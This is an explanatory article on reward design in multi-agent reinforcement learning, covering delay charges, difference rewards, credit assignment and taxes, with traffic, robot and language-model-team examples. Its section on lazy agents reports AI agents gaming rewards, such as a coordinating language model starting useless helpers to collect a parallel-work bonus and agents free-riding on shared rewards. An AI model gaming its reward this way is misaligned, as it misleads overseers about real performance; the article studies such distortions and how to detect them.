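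None of these studies measures how much the risk of a crash rises with each extra minute of delay, so they don't show how steeply a frustration term should rise. It seems better to penalize the danger directly. If the simulation includes drivers who accept shorter gaps the longer they wait, a penalty for collisions or near misses already penalizes long delays, and the designer doesn't have to guess how steep a frustration term should be.

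### Preventing endless waits

A penalty that grows with the wait can also stop a system from sacrificing one agent indefinitely, whether the agents are robots or people. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. Suppose a traffic light loses 1 point per decision while a car waits on a side road, and each penalty counts only 0.8 times as much for every decision it is postponed. Leaving the car there for ever loses 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 points. If giving it a green light would lose 8 points through delay on the main road, the light never changes. If the penalty grows as the car waits, the loss from leaving it there eventually exceeds 8 points.

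Crites and Barto ran an early test of a rising cost on four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. Each lift had its own learning agent, and the agents shared a single team cost based on squared waits. When everyone was travelling down, the average wait was 14.7 seconds and 0.07% of passengers waited more than a minute, compared with 15.1 seconds and 0.25% for the conventional method with the lowest average wait. With some upward traffic added, which had not been part of the training, the learning agents still had a lower average wait than the best conventional method (16.9 seconds against 17.9) and slightly lower squared waits. But 1.40% of their passengers waited more than a minute, against 0.50%, so a low sum of squared waits doesn't guarantee few long waits. Crites and Barto didn't train any agents on plain waiting time, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of squaring.

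Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, compared 30 rewards at a simulated junction in Greater Manchester, where one learning agent controlled the lights for vehicles and pedestrians. At peak demand, the average waits in seconds included:

| Reward based on | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 10.7 | 17.7 |
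| Squared queue length | 10.9 | 18.6 |
| Delay, equal weights | 8.6 | 849.5 |
| Delay, 95% of the weight on pedestrians | 11.4 | 30.3 |

The squared version did slightly worse than the linear one, but this is weak evidence against frustration terms because the squared version squares the number of vehicles queuing rather than each vehicle's waiting time. Ten cars that have just stopped incur a penalty of 100, while one car stuck for ten minutes incurs a penalty of 1.

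The delay reward is more worrying, because pedestrians waited about 850 seconds under it even though its penalty grows with the wait. The formula adds up the time each vehicle has lost since it arrived and penalizes the agent for the total again at each decision. Each run lasted 30 minutes, so people who arrived at random and never got a green light would have waited about 900 seconds on average, which means the light had practically stopped serving pedestrians. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton suggest that mixing different measures for vehicles and pedestrians may have contributed. Shifting the weight towards pedestrians largely prevented this starvation, which the growing penalty had failed to do.

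*A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, the 2026 study mentioned at the start, uses a rising penalty on only one of its two networks. On that network, a grid of 25 junctions, the framework penalizes each light every 5 seconds by the length of its queues plus 0.2 for each second of accumulated waiting. A lone car at a red light therefore adds 90 points in its first minute and 324 over two minutes, so doubling the wait multiplies the penalty by 3.6.

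The researchers left the term out for Monaco because it made the reward too erratic, and they also removed waiting time from the lights' observations. Their reason is plausible, since a cost that rises this fast magnifies differences between waits. But they report no run with the term in Monaco or without it on the grid. They also measured success by average queue length and speed, which would not reveal a few cars stuck on a side street. Their results therefore don't show whether dropping the term caused starvation in Monaco.

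Threshold penalties can speed up training without changing the result much. Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2024), in *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles*, trained a traffic light on average delay, with a large extra penalty whenever a side-street queue passed a set length. They added a second penalty for changing the lights while a long queue still had green. Together, the penalties made training significantly faster but hardly changed the final network. The threshold matters more in their second controller, which takes over when a bus approaches and has bus delay as its basic reward. There, the penalty for side-street queues limits how far the light favours the bus over other traffic.

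Hard limits are an alternative to a frustration cost. Kwesiga and colleagues also set a maximum green time, after which the controller can't choose the same phase again. Such a limit needs no curve or weight and adds no noise to the reward. But with four phases and no fixed order, the controller could stay within this limit while alternating between two phases forever, so the other two would never get a green. A maximum red time for each phase would prevent that.

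### Whose reward should include frustration?

Adding a frustration term to a delayed agent's reward changes how that agent behaves. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) trained a simulated pedestrian and driver who meet at a zebra crossing. Each gets 40 points for arriving, loses half a point per second, and loses 40 points in a collision. This time penalty is linear, and the paper doesn't call it frustration, but it is easy to work out from these numbers what would happen if the penalty per second grew over time.

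Suppose that after 10 seconds the pedestrian can either cross at some risk or wait another 10 seconds and cross safely. Leaving aside the smaller parts of the reward, waiting lowers the reward by 5 points, while a collision would turn a reward of 35 into −40. Crossing is the better choice if the risk of collision is below 5/75, or about 7%. After 30 seconds, the limit is about 8%. If the linear cost is replaced with 0.025 times the square of the time in seconds, which equals the linear cost at 20 seconds, the limit becomes about 10% after 10 seconds and 30% after 30 seconds, so the pedestrian learns to take greater risks the longer it waits.

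That may be what a designer wants when simulating people, who do grow impatient, but in a robot it creates a new danger. It also doesn't make the other agent considerate unless that agent learns to avoid being pushed.

Putting the same term in the reward of the agent that causes the delay changes only that agent's behaviour. A moves aside sooner when B has been waiting for a long time, and B waits as calmly as before. Wang and colleagues' driver faces a charge of this general type. It loses 30 points for failing to yield to a pedestrian near the crossing, but the loss is the same however long the pedestrian has waited. A delay charge normally belongs in the causer's reward. If the one delayed is human, the simulation should include the human's impatience as behaviour, and the machine's reward should include a penalty for causing it.

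B's frustration can be included in both A's reward and B's reward without double counting, as long as each agent learns only from its own reward. It then enters each agent's decisions once, which is the purpose of a full charge. If the designer adds the two rewards together, as in a team reward, the sum contains B's frustration twice and A gives way too readily. The same thing happens when a designer adds a delay charge to a team reward. Reward exchange causes a milder version of this error, depending on how much reward the agents share.

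A single reward can also count the same harm twice under different names. In the invented curve above, a two-minute wait feels like 142 seconds, so the charge should be 142, not 120 for the delay plus 142 for the frustration. The reward also counts crashes by impatient drivers twice if the designer makes the frustration term steeper to allow for them and penalises them separately.

### Anger and guilt

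*Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) replaces the curve with a model of emotion. It simulates 400 agents who need food from a shop that serves eight at a time. An agent can stand in the queue or jump it. Agents who see someone jump respond with negative emotions, which cause shame or guilt in the jumper. An agent loses 1 point for breaking the queueing rule and receiving negative emotion, gains 1 for keeping it and receiving positive emotion, and loses 500 for starving to death. The anger is a response to the broken rule and doesn't depend on how long the jump delays anyone.

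| Agents | Kept to the queue | Deaths | Average wait, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | Always | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| Jump whenever they can't get food | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Learn from sanctions alone | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe: sanctions, emotions and foresight | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

Noe agents did about as well as agents that had to obey, and they settled into queuing after about 100 steps, compared with 1,500 for agents that learned from sanctions alone. Waits in the third row were short because so many agents had died that the queue was short. Emotion may not fully explain the Noe agents' results, because they also estimate the consequences of keeping or breaking the rule. The agents in the third row do not, and Tzeng and colleagues didn't test foresight without emotion.

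Guilt aversion is closer to a delay charge because it depends on how much the other agent loses. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a cost from agent i's reward when i believes it has let agent j down:

guilt = θ × the larger of 0 and (the reward i believes j expects − the reward j gets)

Here θ is the agent's sensitivity to guilt. The term applies Battigalli and colleagues' idea of a disappointed expectation to the reward of the agent that caused the disappointment. The guilt penalty in Mashayekhi and colleagues' traffic simulation instead compared how much two cars had lost, without considering what either expected.

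Nguyen and colleagues tested it on the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters get 40 points each if both hunt a stag and 20 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that hunter gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players can get stuck hunting hares, because hunting a stag alone earns nothing. Suppose each believes the other expects 25. Joining a partner who is hunting hares earns 20 but leaves the partner 5 short, so the guilt is 5θ. Hunting the stag earns 0 and lets the partner earn 30, so there is no guilt. If θ is above 4, hunting the stag is better whatever the partner does, and hunting hares together is no longer a stable outcome.

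In a small-grid version of the game, selfish learners failed to cooperate even when they started next to the stag. Agents with guilt learned to cooperate from either starting point. When they started near the hares, they learned faster than agents penalized for unequal rewards, and fastest if they kept updating their beliefs about what the partner expected. The researchers made this easier by telling each agent after every game whether its partner had cooperated.

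The method works only if the partner expects something better than the bad outcome. If each hunter believes the other expects only 20, settling for hares disappoints nobody and no value of θ helps. The experiments didn't involve delay, but the same weakness would be serious in the corridor. When A first blocks B, B expects the trip to take 20 steps and it takes 32, so A's guilt is 12θ. If A blocks the corridor every day, B comes to expect 32 steps, and A's guilt falls to zero while B still loses 12 steps a day. A designer who wants to use guilt for delay should therefore fix the expected time at what B would need if A weren't in the way. Guilt then becomes an ordinary delay charge weighted by θ.

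## Training agents to respond to the charge

An agent may learn nothing from a delay charge even if the charge has the right size and weight. It learns by comparing the rewards that follow different actions, so it has to connect the charge with the action that caused it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

Sometimes the agent cannot observe whom it delays, as when robot A couldn't see B coming down the corridor and stayed despite the charge.

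The delay can also come long after the action. Suppose A must decide whether to leave the corridor 40 steps before B arrives, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. The charge of 12 then counts as 12 × 0.95⁴⁰, or about 1.5, which is less than the 4 steps A would lose by moving, so A would stay. With a factor of 0.99, the charge counts as about 8, so A should move. But A has taken 40 actions by the time it is charged, and it still has to learn which of them led to the charge.

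A team reward also makes it harder for an agent to detect the effect of its own actions, because the reward includes the random variation in everyone else's results. Suppose a hundred robots share a team reward, and each one's travel time varies randomly by about 10 steps from run to run. The total then varies by about 100 steps, while A's choice in the corridor changes it by 8. A would have to try each action about 1,250 times to reduce the random error in the comparison to half the size of the effect. If A's reward contained only its own time and an exact charge for B's delay, about 13 tries of each action would be enough.

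### The difference reward

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) ask which private rewards will make a group of learners achieve a good result together. They point out that a designer can replace an agent's reward entirely, while a regulator can only add incentives to what people already want.

Their best-known answer is the difference reward, which is the group's result minus the result the group would have had without the agent. Suppose the group's result is minus everyone's total travel time. The difference reward for agent i then follows in three steps:

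1. With i present, the result is −(i's time) − (the others' time with i present).
2. Without i, the result is −(the others' time without i).
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives −(i's time) − (the others' time with i present − the others' time without i).

The last bracket is the imposed delay, so:

difference reward = −own time − imposed delay

This is a delay charge with a weight of 1 and the agent's absence as the baseline. In the corridor, suppose A needs 30 steps to finish its job if it stays and 34 if it moves aside. B needs 32 steps if A stays and 20 otherwise.

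| | Group's result | Result without A | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays | −62 | −20 | −42 |
| A moves aside | −54 | −20 | −34 |

The identity holds only if the group's result includes travel time alone. If the result also includes deliveries, the difference reward credits agent A for the deliveries that A makes possible.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) describes two properties that a private reward should have. It should be "factored", meaning that a change in an agent's action raises its reward if and only if it raises the group's result. It should also be learnable, meaning that the agent can discern how its own actions affect its reward.

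The difference reward is factored because A cannot influence what the group's result would be without A. The result without A is −20 in both rows of the table, so when the group's result rises by 8, A's reward does too. A team reward is also factored, but it is hard to learn from in a large group. A's own travel time is easy to learn from but is not factored, even though the robots' times add up to the group's total. The difference reward largely avoids this trade-off because it removes the times of robots that A doesn't affect. Robots at the far end of the warehouse take the same time with or without A, so their times cancel in the subtraction, along with any random variation.

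### Deleting an agent from the record

Wolpert and Tumer call their version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. They take the record of what happened, set some entries to zero and recalculate the group's result, rather than rerunning the system without the agent.

This takes little computation, but it can give the wrong reward if the designer deletes too little. If A stays and the designer deletes only A's entries, the record still contains B's detour. The result without A is then −32 instead of −20. A's reward is −30 for staying and −34 for moving aside, so A stays.

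The remedy is to delete everything that A's action can affect, which the paper calls the effect set. With B's whole trip deleted as well, the result without A is 0, and A's reward is −62 for staying and −54 for moving. The gap of 8 is correct again. But A's reward now includes all the random variation in B's trip, so a larger effect set makes learning harder. Wolpert and Tumer sometimes leave weakly affected agents out of the set, accepting a reward that is not quite factored.

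They tested the idea on data networks that suffer from Braess' paradox, in which a new road makes everyone slower. In their road example, six drivers choose between two routes. Each route has one stretch that takes 10 units of time multiplied by the number of drivers on it, and another that takes 50 units plus one for each driver. With three drivers on each route, the trip takes 83 units. A new link, which takes 10 units plus one for each driver, then connects the two faster stretches.

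The first driver to use the link has a travel time of 81, which is 2 less than before, but the other five drivers' combined travel time rises by 28. Selfish drivers keep switching until two are on each of the three paths, and each driver's travel time is then 92. With a difference reward, switching would lower the first driver's reward by 26, so the link would stay empty.

In a simulated data network of the same shape, with four packets to send, the average cost per packet was:

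| | Without the new link | With the new link |
|---|---|---|
| Each router minimises its own packets' cost | 72.0 | 87.4 |
| Learners with an approximate difference reward | 72.3 | 73.4 |

In these runs, however, an exact calculation based on full knowledge of the network sometimes replaced the learner's own estimate. Without that help, the learners did only about as well as selfish routing on this network, and worse than selfish routing on a larger one. The reward encouraged the right behavior, but the simple learning method (copying the most similar past case) often couldn't learn it.

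### Hidden gifts

Agents that fail to cooperate can look selfish when they have actually failed to learn. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a test that separates the two. Two agents in a small grid world each have a locked door, and there is one key. An agent gets 0.5 points for opening its own door, and both get 1 more point when both doors are open, so the first agent has to drop the key after using it.

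Dropping the key carries no penalty and can triple the agent's reward, from 0.5 to 1.5, so even a purely selfish agent should do it. But each agent sees only the nine cells around it. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other agent dropped it or never touched it, which is why Malenfant and Richards call the drop a hidden gift. The reward for dropping the key also comes late, and only if the other agent has already learned to use a key.

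With all nine learning methods tested, including several designed for credit assignment in teams, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With four of the methods (VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN), the agents stopped dropping the key altogether. These four train the agents through a shared estimate of the team's value, and the researchers suspect that noise from unrewarded agents swamped the signal. A fifth method, COMA, compares each action with the agent's alternatives, much as a difference reward does, but uses a learned critic to make the comparison. Its estimates became unstable, and it failed too.

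Telling the agents their last action helped, but only with the simplest method tested, a plain policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. An agent that remembered its own actions could connect the later reward with having dropped the key. When agents received their last eight actions in a scrambled order, success fell almost to zero. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

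Results still varied a lot during training, because the value of dropping the key depends on what the other agent has learned so far. Malenfant and Richards added a correction to each learning step to account for this. The version that worked best uses the agent's own policy in place of the other's, so neither agent needs access to the other's policy. This version made success more consistent, but it requires the designer to separate the shared part of the reward from the individual part.

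They also tried changing the reward. An extra point for dropping the key after opening the door made agents learn faster. A penalty for every step an agent kept the key after opening its door backfired, and the agents seemed to avoid the key altogether.

The sizes of the rewards may explain this. An untrained agent that picks among six actions at random keeps the key for about five more steps after opening its door. The paper gives the penalty as 0.5 in one place and 1 in another. Even at 0.5, the agent earns 0.5 points for opening the door and then loses about 2.5 over those five steps, so it first learns not to open the door. A delay charge on a shared tool could fail in the same way if an agent learns to leave the tool alone before it learns to hand it over. Starting with a small charge and raising it later might prevent this, though the experiment didn't test that.

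### Helping the agent notice

PRIMAL directly trains its network to notice when the robot is blocking another, using an extra output that predicts this. The simulator provides the correct answer at every training step, so the network gets frequent feedback even when penalties are rare. To predict well, the network has to detect signs of a blockage in the robot's observations, and the part that chooses moves can use the same signs. This cannot help when the observations contain no such signs, as when B is still out of sight. Agents then need messages, a memory or a wider view.

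### A planner that learns the tax

A designer who can't measure the delay could let another learner set the charge. In the LOPT system of Hua and colleagues, a central planner observes the whole environment and every agent's action. It then sets a tax rate for each agent and decides what share of the revenue each one receives:

reward after tax = own reward − tax rate × own reward + share × total tax collected

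The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, plus a term that pushes it to pay out about as much as it collects.

One test is a game called Escape Room, in which one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Both would rather be at the door, so selfish learners fail to solve the game. If the planner taxes the reward for leaving at 60% and gives the revenue to the agent at the lever, the agent that leaves keeps 4 points and the one at the lever gets −1 + 6 = 5, which makes pulling the lever worthwhile.

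With LOPT, the agents needed only one step to reach the best possible totals, which were 9 points with two agents and 8 with three agents when two have to pull the lever. Some rival methods came close but were less stable, with agents abandoning cooperation during training.

In a five-agent version of the river-cleaning game, LOPT also earned more than the three methods Hua and colleagues compared it with. One agent became a full-time cleaner, two cleaned part of the time and two only picked apples. LOPT taxed the apple pickers heavily and gave the cleaner a large allowance.

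These results show that a planner can find useful charges without anyone measuring an externality. But the planner has to learn from the total reward, so in a large group it faces the same noise as an agent trained on a team reward. Hua and colleagues prove that the planner approximates the right tax, but their proof ignores the agents' influence on one another, which is the reason for having a tax. A percentage tax also becomes a subsidy when rewards are negative. If a robot loses 1 point per step, a 60% tax reduces its loss to 0.4 points.

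### Estimating what would have happened

In Psarou and colleagues' routing study, measuring each car's imposed delay took millions of extra simulations. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, estimate each agent's effect from runs the designer already has. Their method is for teams whose members act in a fixed order and share one reward:

1. Run the team many times, recording every agent's action and the team's reward.
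2. Fit a regression that gives each action a number of points, so that the points add up to the team's reward as closely as possible.
3. For each agent, compare the predicted reward after its actual action with the average over the actions it might have taken, allowing for how later agents would respond.

The baseline is thus the agent's average behaviour rather than its absence. Suppose A currently stays in the corridor 70% of the time. The two robots together lose 12 steps when it stays and 4 when it moves, or 9.6 on average. Relative to that average, staying earns A −2.4 and moving earns +5.6. The gap is still 8, so the change of baseline doesn't affect which action is better.

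Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on simulated teams in which each agent picks one of four actions. Every method could evaluate the team's reward the same number of times. The scores are regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, so lower is better:

| Source of each agent's reward | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| Replays with one agent's action changed | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
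| COSAC's estimates | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.102 |

With two agents, the team reward works slightly better than estimating individual effects, which is worthwhile only as the team grows. The replays did worst because they used up part of the evaluation budget that could have gone into training. They lose much of this disadvantage when reruns take little time, as in a fast simulator.

Adding up points for separate actions misses effects that depend on a combination of actions. If two robots, one behind the other, must both move before a third can pass, no number of points for either move alone is right. Deshmukh and colleagues show the same weakness in a game where the reward depends on whether two agents' choices match in a certain way. The simple regression explained 18% of the variation in new rewards, and adding a term for every pair of actions raised this to 64%. A warehouse of a hundred robots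 has 4,950 pairs of robots, so the designer would have to limit such terms to robots near each other.

### Changing the best policy or only speeding up learning

A delay charge is meant to change which policy is best for A. Another common form of reward shaping, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged and only helps the agent find it sooner. The designer gives every situation a number, its potential, and adds a term to the reward at each step:

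added reward = γ × potential of the new situation − potential of the old situation

Here γ is the discount factor, the 0.95 or 0.99 in the earlier example. Over a whole episode, each potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, and after discounting the two cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, only the potential of the starting situation remains. The agent can't change where it started, so the added terms don't change which policies are better than others.

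This means a potential can't replace a delay charge. Suppose there is no discounting, and the potential is −12 while A blocks the corridor and 0 otherwise. A loses 12 points when it starts blocking and gets them back when it stops, even if that is at the end of the episode. The potential therefore adds no net penalty for blocking B.

A real charge and a potential can work well together, though. Suppose A parks where it will delay B, and is charged 12 points when the delay happens 40 steps later. The designer adds a potential equal to minus the delay that A's position is likely to cause, so A loses 12 points as soon as it parks. When the real charge arrives, the potential returns to zero, which gives A 12 points back and cancels the charge. A's total is the same as without the potential, but the penalty comes right after the action that caused the delay.

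Shaping would not help if the discount factor were 0.95, because it preserves the best policy even when that policy is to stay. The designer would have to use a higher discount factor or apply the charge itself when A parks.

The difference reward gives A a different best action than a reward for A's own time would. It equals the team reward minus a term that A cannot influence. Subtracting that term doesn't change which action is best for A, and it makes that action easier to learn.

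### Teams of language models

Designers now face the same credit problem when they train teams of language models, which are programs that generate text. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a pair of models on mathematics problems in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. One model, the Thinker, writes out some reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the answer. With a shared reward, the Thinker gets full credit for a correct answer even if the Solver would have found it alone.

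Their method, CCPO, has the Solver also answer without the Thinker:

Thinker's credit = score of the pair − score of the Solver alone

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 for changing the Solver's answer from wrong to correct, 0 for making no difference to the score, and −1 for changing the answer from correct to wrong. This is a difference reward. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver gets a mixture of the two scores instead.

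The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the test sets:

| Models | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small, between 5 and 11 questions out of 500. AMC23 has only 40 questions, so its large swings in both directions are weak evidence. Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward. With a different training algorithm, one pair's MATH500 score fell from 87.0 to 84.4. A difference reward has little noise to remove when there are only two agents, so a small benefit is unsurprising.

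Deshmukh and colleagues tried COSAC on a team of four models that plan, write, review and finish a short program. The team's only score is the fraction of tests the finished program passes. Averaged over training, the score was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with a shared reward. But one of the ten programming tasks accounted for 81% of the gain, and in 22 of 30 paired runs both methods reached the same final score. These results are evidence that COSAC speeds up learning on some tasks, but not that it produces better programs by the end of training.

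A shared reward can also work well on its own. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, train teams of four copies of a language model that can message each other but have no assigned roles. Every agent gets the same reward, which includes a charge for the tokens (pieces of words) that the team generates:

team reward = S × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the team's token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half its allowance gets 0.875, and one that uses all of it gets 0.75. The charge applies only to teams that succeed, because otherwise a team likely to fail would gain by giving up early.

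In one task, each agent holds a private number and the team has to list all of them in order. Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, but teams succeeded only 13% of the time when each agent was rewarded just for its own correct list. Sending a number helps only the others, so the individually rewarded agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers and often never sent their own. In a second task, agents searched a maze for an exit, and individual rewards worked about as well as the shared one. Any agent could find the exit itself, and each gained from its teammates' reports.

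Agents probably learned more from the shared reward here than in the hidden-gifts test because they could see what others gave them. They read each other's messages, and their instructions explained that they had to exchange numbers. The training method also reduces noise by running eight teams on the same problem and comparing their rewards, so a team gets no credit just because the problem is easy. Still, Jha and colleagues trained only once per condition, and in the number task all methods performed poorly with teams of sixteen agents.

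The token charge counts every agent's tokens equally, so it gives others' effort a weight of 1. But it spreads the penalty for one agent's waste over the whole team. In the maze task, four agents share an allowance of 32,768 tokens, and 1,000 wasted tokens lower everyone's reward by less than 0.01. If all eight teams being compared succeed, their rewards differ only because of token use, and the method rescales them to make these small differences large. The comparisons with individual rewards kept the token charge in place, so they don't isolate its effect.

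The charge also doesn't measure how long agents keep each other waiting. All of them run on one server, so an agent that generates a long text can delay the rest. Jha and colleagues address this with a rule instead of a reward. The server generates at most 1,024 tokens per agent request, so other agents can run in between.

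## How the charge distorts behaviour, and how to detect it

Training favours any behaviour that lowers the charge, whether or not it spares others delay. An agent can learn to stand aside when nobody gains by it, or to hold others up where the designer doesn't measure the delay. The training reward often looks good in these cases, so the designer has to check other figures for the distortion.

### Two considerate robots at a doorway

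Robots A and B reach a doorway from opposite sides, and each can go or wait. If both go, they collide and each loses 10. If only one goes, the one that waits loses 1. If both wait, each loses 2.

Suppose each robot counts only its own loss, and B goes with probability p. On average, A loses 10p by going and p + 2(1 − p) by waiting. The two are equal when p = 2/11. If both robots go with that probability, neither can do better by changing, so this is a mixed equilibrium ("mixed" because the robots choose at random). They collide 3% of the time and both wait 67% of the time.

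Now let each robot also pay for all of the other's losses, at weight w. Going and waiting are equally good when:

10(1 + w)p + w(1 − p) = p + 2(1 + w)(1 − p)

which gives p = (2 + w)/(11(1 + w)). If the designer charges for delay but not for the other robot's damage in a collision, the result is p = (2 + w)/(11 + w) instead.

| Charge | Each robot goes | Both wait | Both go | Average loss, both robots |
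|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 67% | 3% | 3.64 |
| All losses, weight 1 | 14% | 75% | 2% | 3.59 |
| All losses, weight 3 | 11% | 79% | 1% | 3.60 |
| Delay only, weight 1 | 25% | 56% | 6% | 3.88 |
| Delay only, weight 3 | 36% | 41% | 13% | 4.66 |

Charging for all losses makes standoffs more common but collisions rarer, so the total loss hardly changes. Charging for delay alone does real damage, because A then pays for keeping B waiting but not for B's share of the loss from a crash, and so A goes too often. A delay charge therefore needs a matching charge for any other harm that hurrying can cause.

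The game has two better equilibria, in which one robot always goes and the other always waits. The robots then lose only 1 in total, and both equilibria exist at every weight under both kinds of charge. Learners are also more likely to reach them, because if B goes slightly more often than in the mixed equilibrium, waiting becomes better for A. A then waits more, which makes going even better for B.

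In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025), two agents had to cross each other's path in a grid world. Each got a reward for reaching the far edge, a large penalty for colliding and a small one for every frame it took. Neither was penalised for delaying the other. Although their starting positions were symmetric, the agent that happened to find the reward first learned to go straight to its target (the "hawk"), while the other learned to step aside or wait (the "dove").

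Hawks and doves do well with their training partners, but not necessarily with strangers. Suppose many hawk-dove pairs learn to use the doorway, and the designer then shuffles the partners. A quarter of the new pairs are two hawks, which collide, and another quarter are two doves, which both wait. The average loss per pair rises from 1 to 6.5.

In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, the learning agents that got stuck at a door had trained separately, as machines from different manufacturers might. The standoff was resolved by adding a target that one agent had to visit first whenever both were equally far from the door. This detour took two steps, and both agents then reached their goals in 13 steps on average. Without it, they were still stuck after 30. A fixed priority rule would also work. The sign of a standoff is time in which both agents stand still while the doorway is empty. Total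 travel time can't identify one, because too high a weight can also lengthen trips in other ways, as it did in the routing study by Psarou and colleagues.

### Agents that leave the work to others

Under a team reward, an agent that does nothing still receives its share. In a large group, the noise in the reward can hide what an agent would gain by helping, and an inexperienced agent's attempts to help may get in a skilled teammate's way. Researchers call an agent that learns to do little a lazy agent.

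McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, found a version of this among agents designed to be selfless. They trained populations of 30 agents, five at a time, on an apple-harvesting game and a river-cleaning game similar to the Melting Pot ones. Each agent's social value orientation set a target for how reward should be split, from everything for itself at 0° to everything for the others at 90°, and the agent was penalised for departing from it. The table gives each population's total reward and its equality, measured from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

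| Target angles | Harvest, total | Harvest, equality | Cleaning, total | Cleaning, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Even when every agent is trained to benefit the others, some agent has to eat the apples for there to be any reward. Most of the 90° agents did the unselfish work, and a few specialised in collecting the reward. A warehouse could develop the same split, with most robots permanently giving way to a handful, and its total travel time might still look excellent. McKee and colleagues therefore also report the median reward, which falls when a few agents take most of the total.

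Their remedy is to vary the angles within a population. Populations with varied angles had higher median rewards, 27.8 against 15.8 in the harvest game and 14.4 against 4.2 in the cleaning game. But the varied populations did best at an average of 75°, and the researchers trained no uniform population at that angle. They compared uniform and varied populations with the same average only at 45°, where variety made little difference to the total reward. The gain may come mostly from keeping the angle below 90°, which would be a simpler lesson for someone choosing a weight.

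Lazy agents also appear in teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under a shared reward among five recurring failures. In another of the five, a model that coordinates others can earn a bonus for parallel work by starting helpers that do nothing useful.

One way to detect a lazy agent is to measure its influence. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes methods that regenerate an agent's message, or suppress the other agents' attention to it, and check whether later decisions change. With robots, the designer can replace one agent with an idle one and see whether the group does worse. If it doesn't, either the agent was contributing nothing or a teammate could take over its work. A difference reward credits an agent only for its own contribution, which removes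 most of the reason to be lazy.

### Charged agents among uncharged ones

A charge can make an agent easy to exploit. Suppose robots A and B meet in the corridor twice, and each is in the other's way once. A robot charged for the full delay moves aside and loses 4 steps, while a robot that isn't charged stays put and the other loses 12.

| | B pays a charge | B pays none |
|---|---|---|
| A pays a charge | A loses 4, B loses 4 | A loses 16, B loses 0 |
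| A pays none | A loses 0, B loses 16 | A loses 12, B loses 12 |

If different companies own the robots, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Charging only A cuts the group's loss from 24 steps to 16, but leaves A's owner worse off than if neither robot were charged. Each company would therefore like the other to install the charge.

*The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern in simulated markets with 10, 50 and 100 producers. Some producers could give part of their earnings to the rest, and the others kept everything. Total earnings rose with the number of sharers, but those that kept everything earned more than the sharers. Each producer optimised a single decision with no memory of earlier rounds, so the sharers could not retaliate.

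Learning agents can be just as exposed to exploitation. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) put one agent trained on the group's total reward into a river-cleaning game with three selfish learners. That agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing.

Their alternative, LASE, has an agent give away part of its own reward and decide separately how much to give each of the others. It estimates how much better off another agent's action left it, compared with the average over the actions that agent might have taken. The larger the difference, the larger the gift, and an agent whose action left it worse off gets nothing. One LASE agent among three selfish learners raised the group's reward about as much as the self-sacrificing agent had, but it did so by rewarding one of them for cleaning, and it got some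 apples itself. With scripted partners, it gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that always picked apples.

A delay charge could similarly give more weight to the time of agents that give way themselves. The designer would have to make sure that an agent that can't give way, such as a robot carrying a long load, doesn't lose its protection.

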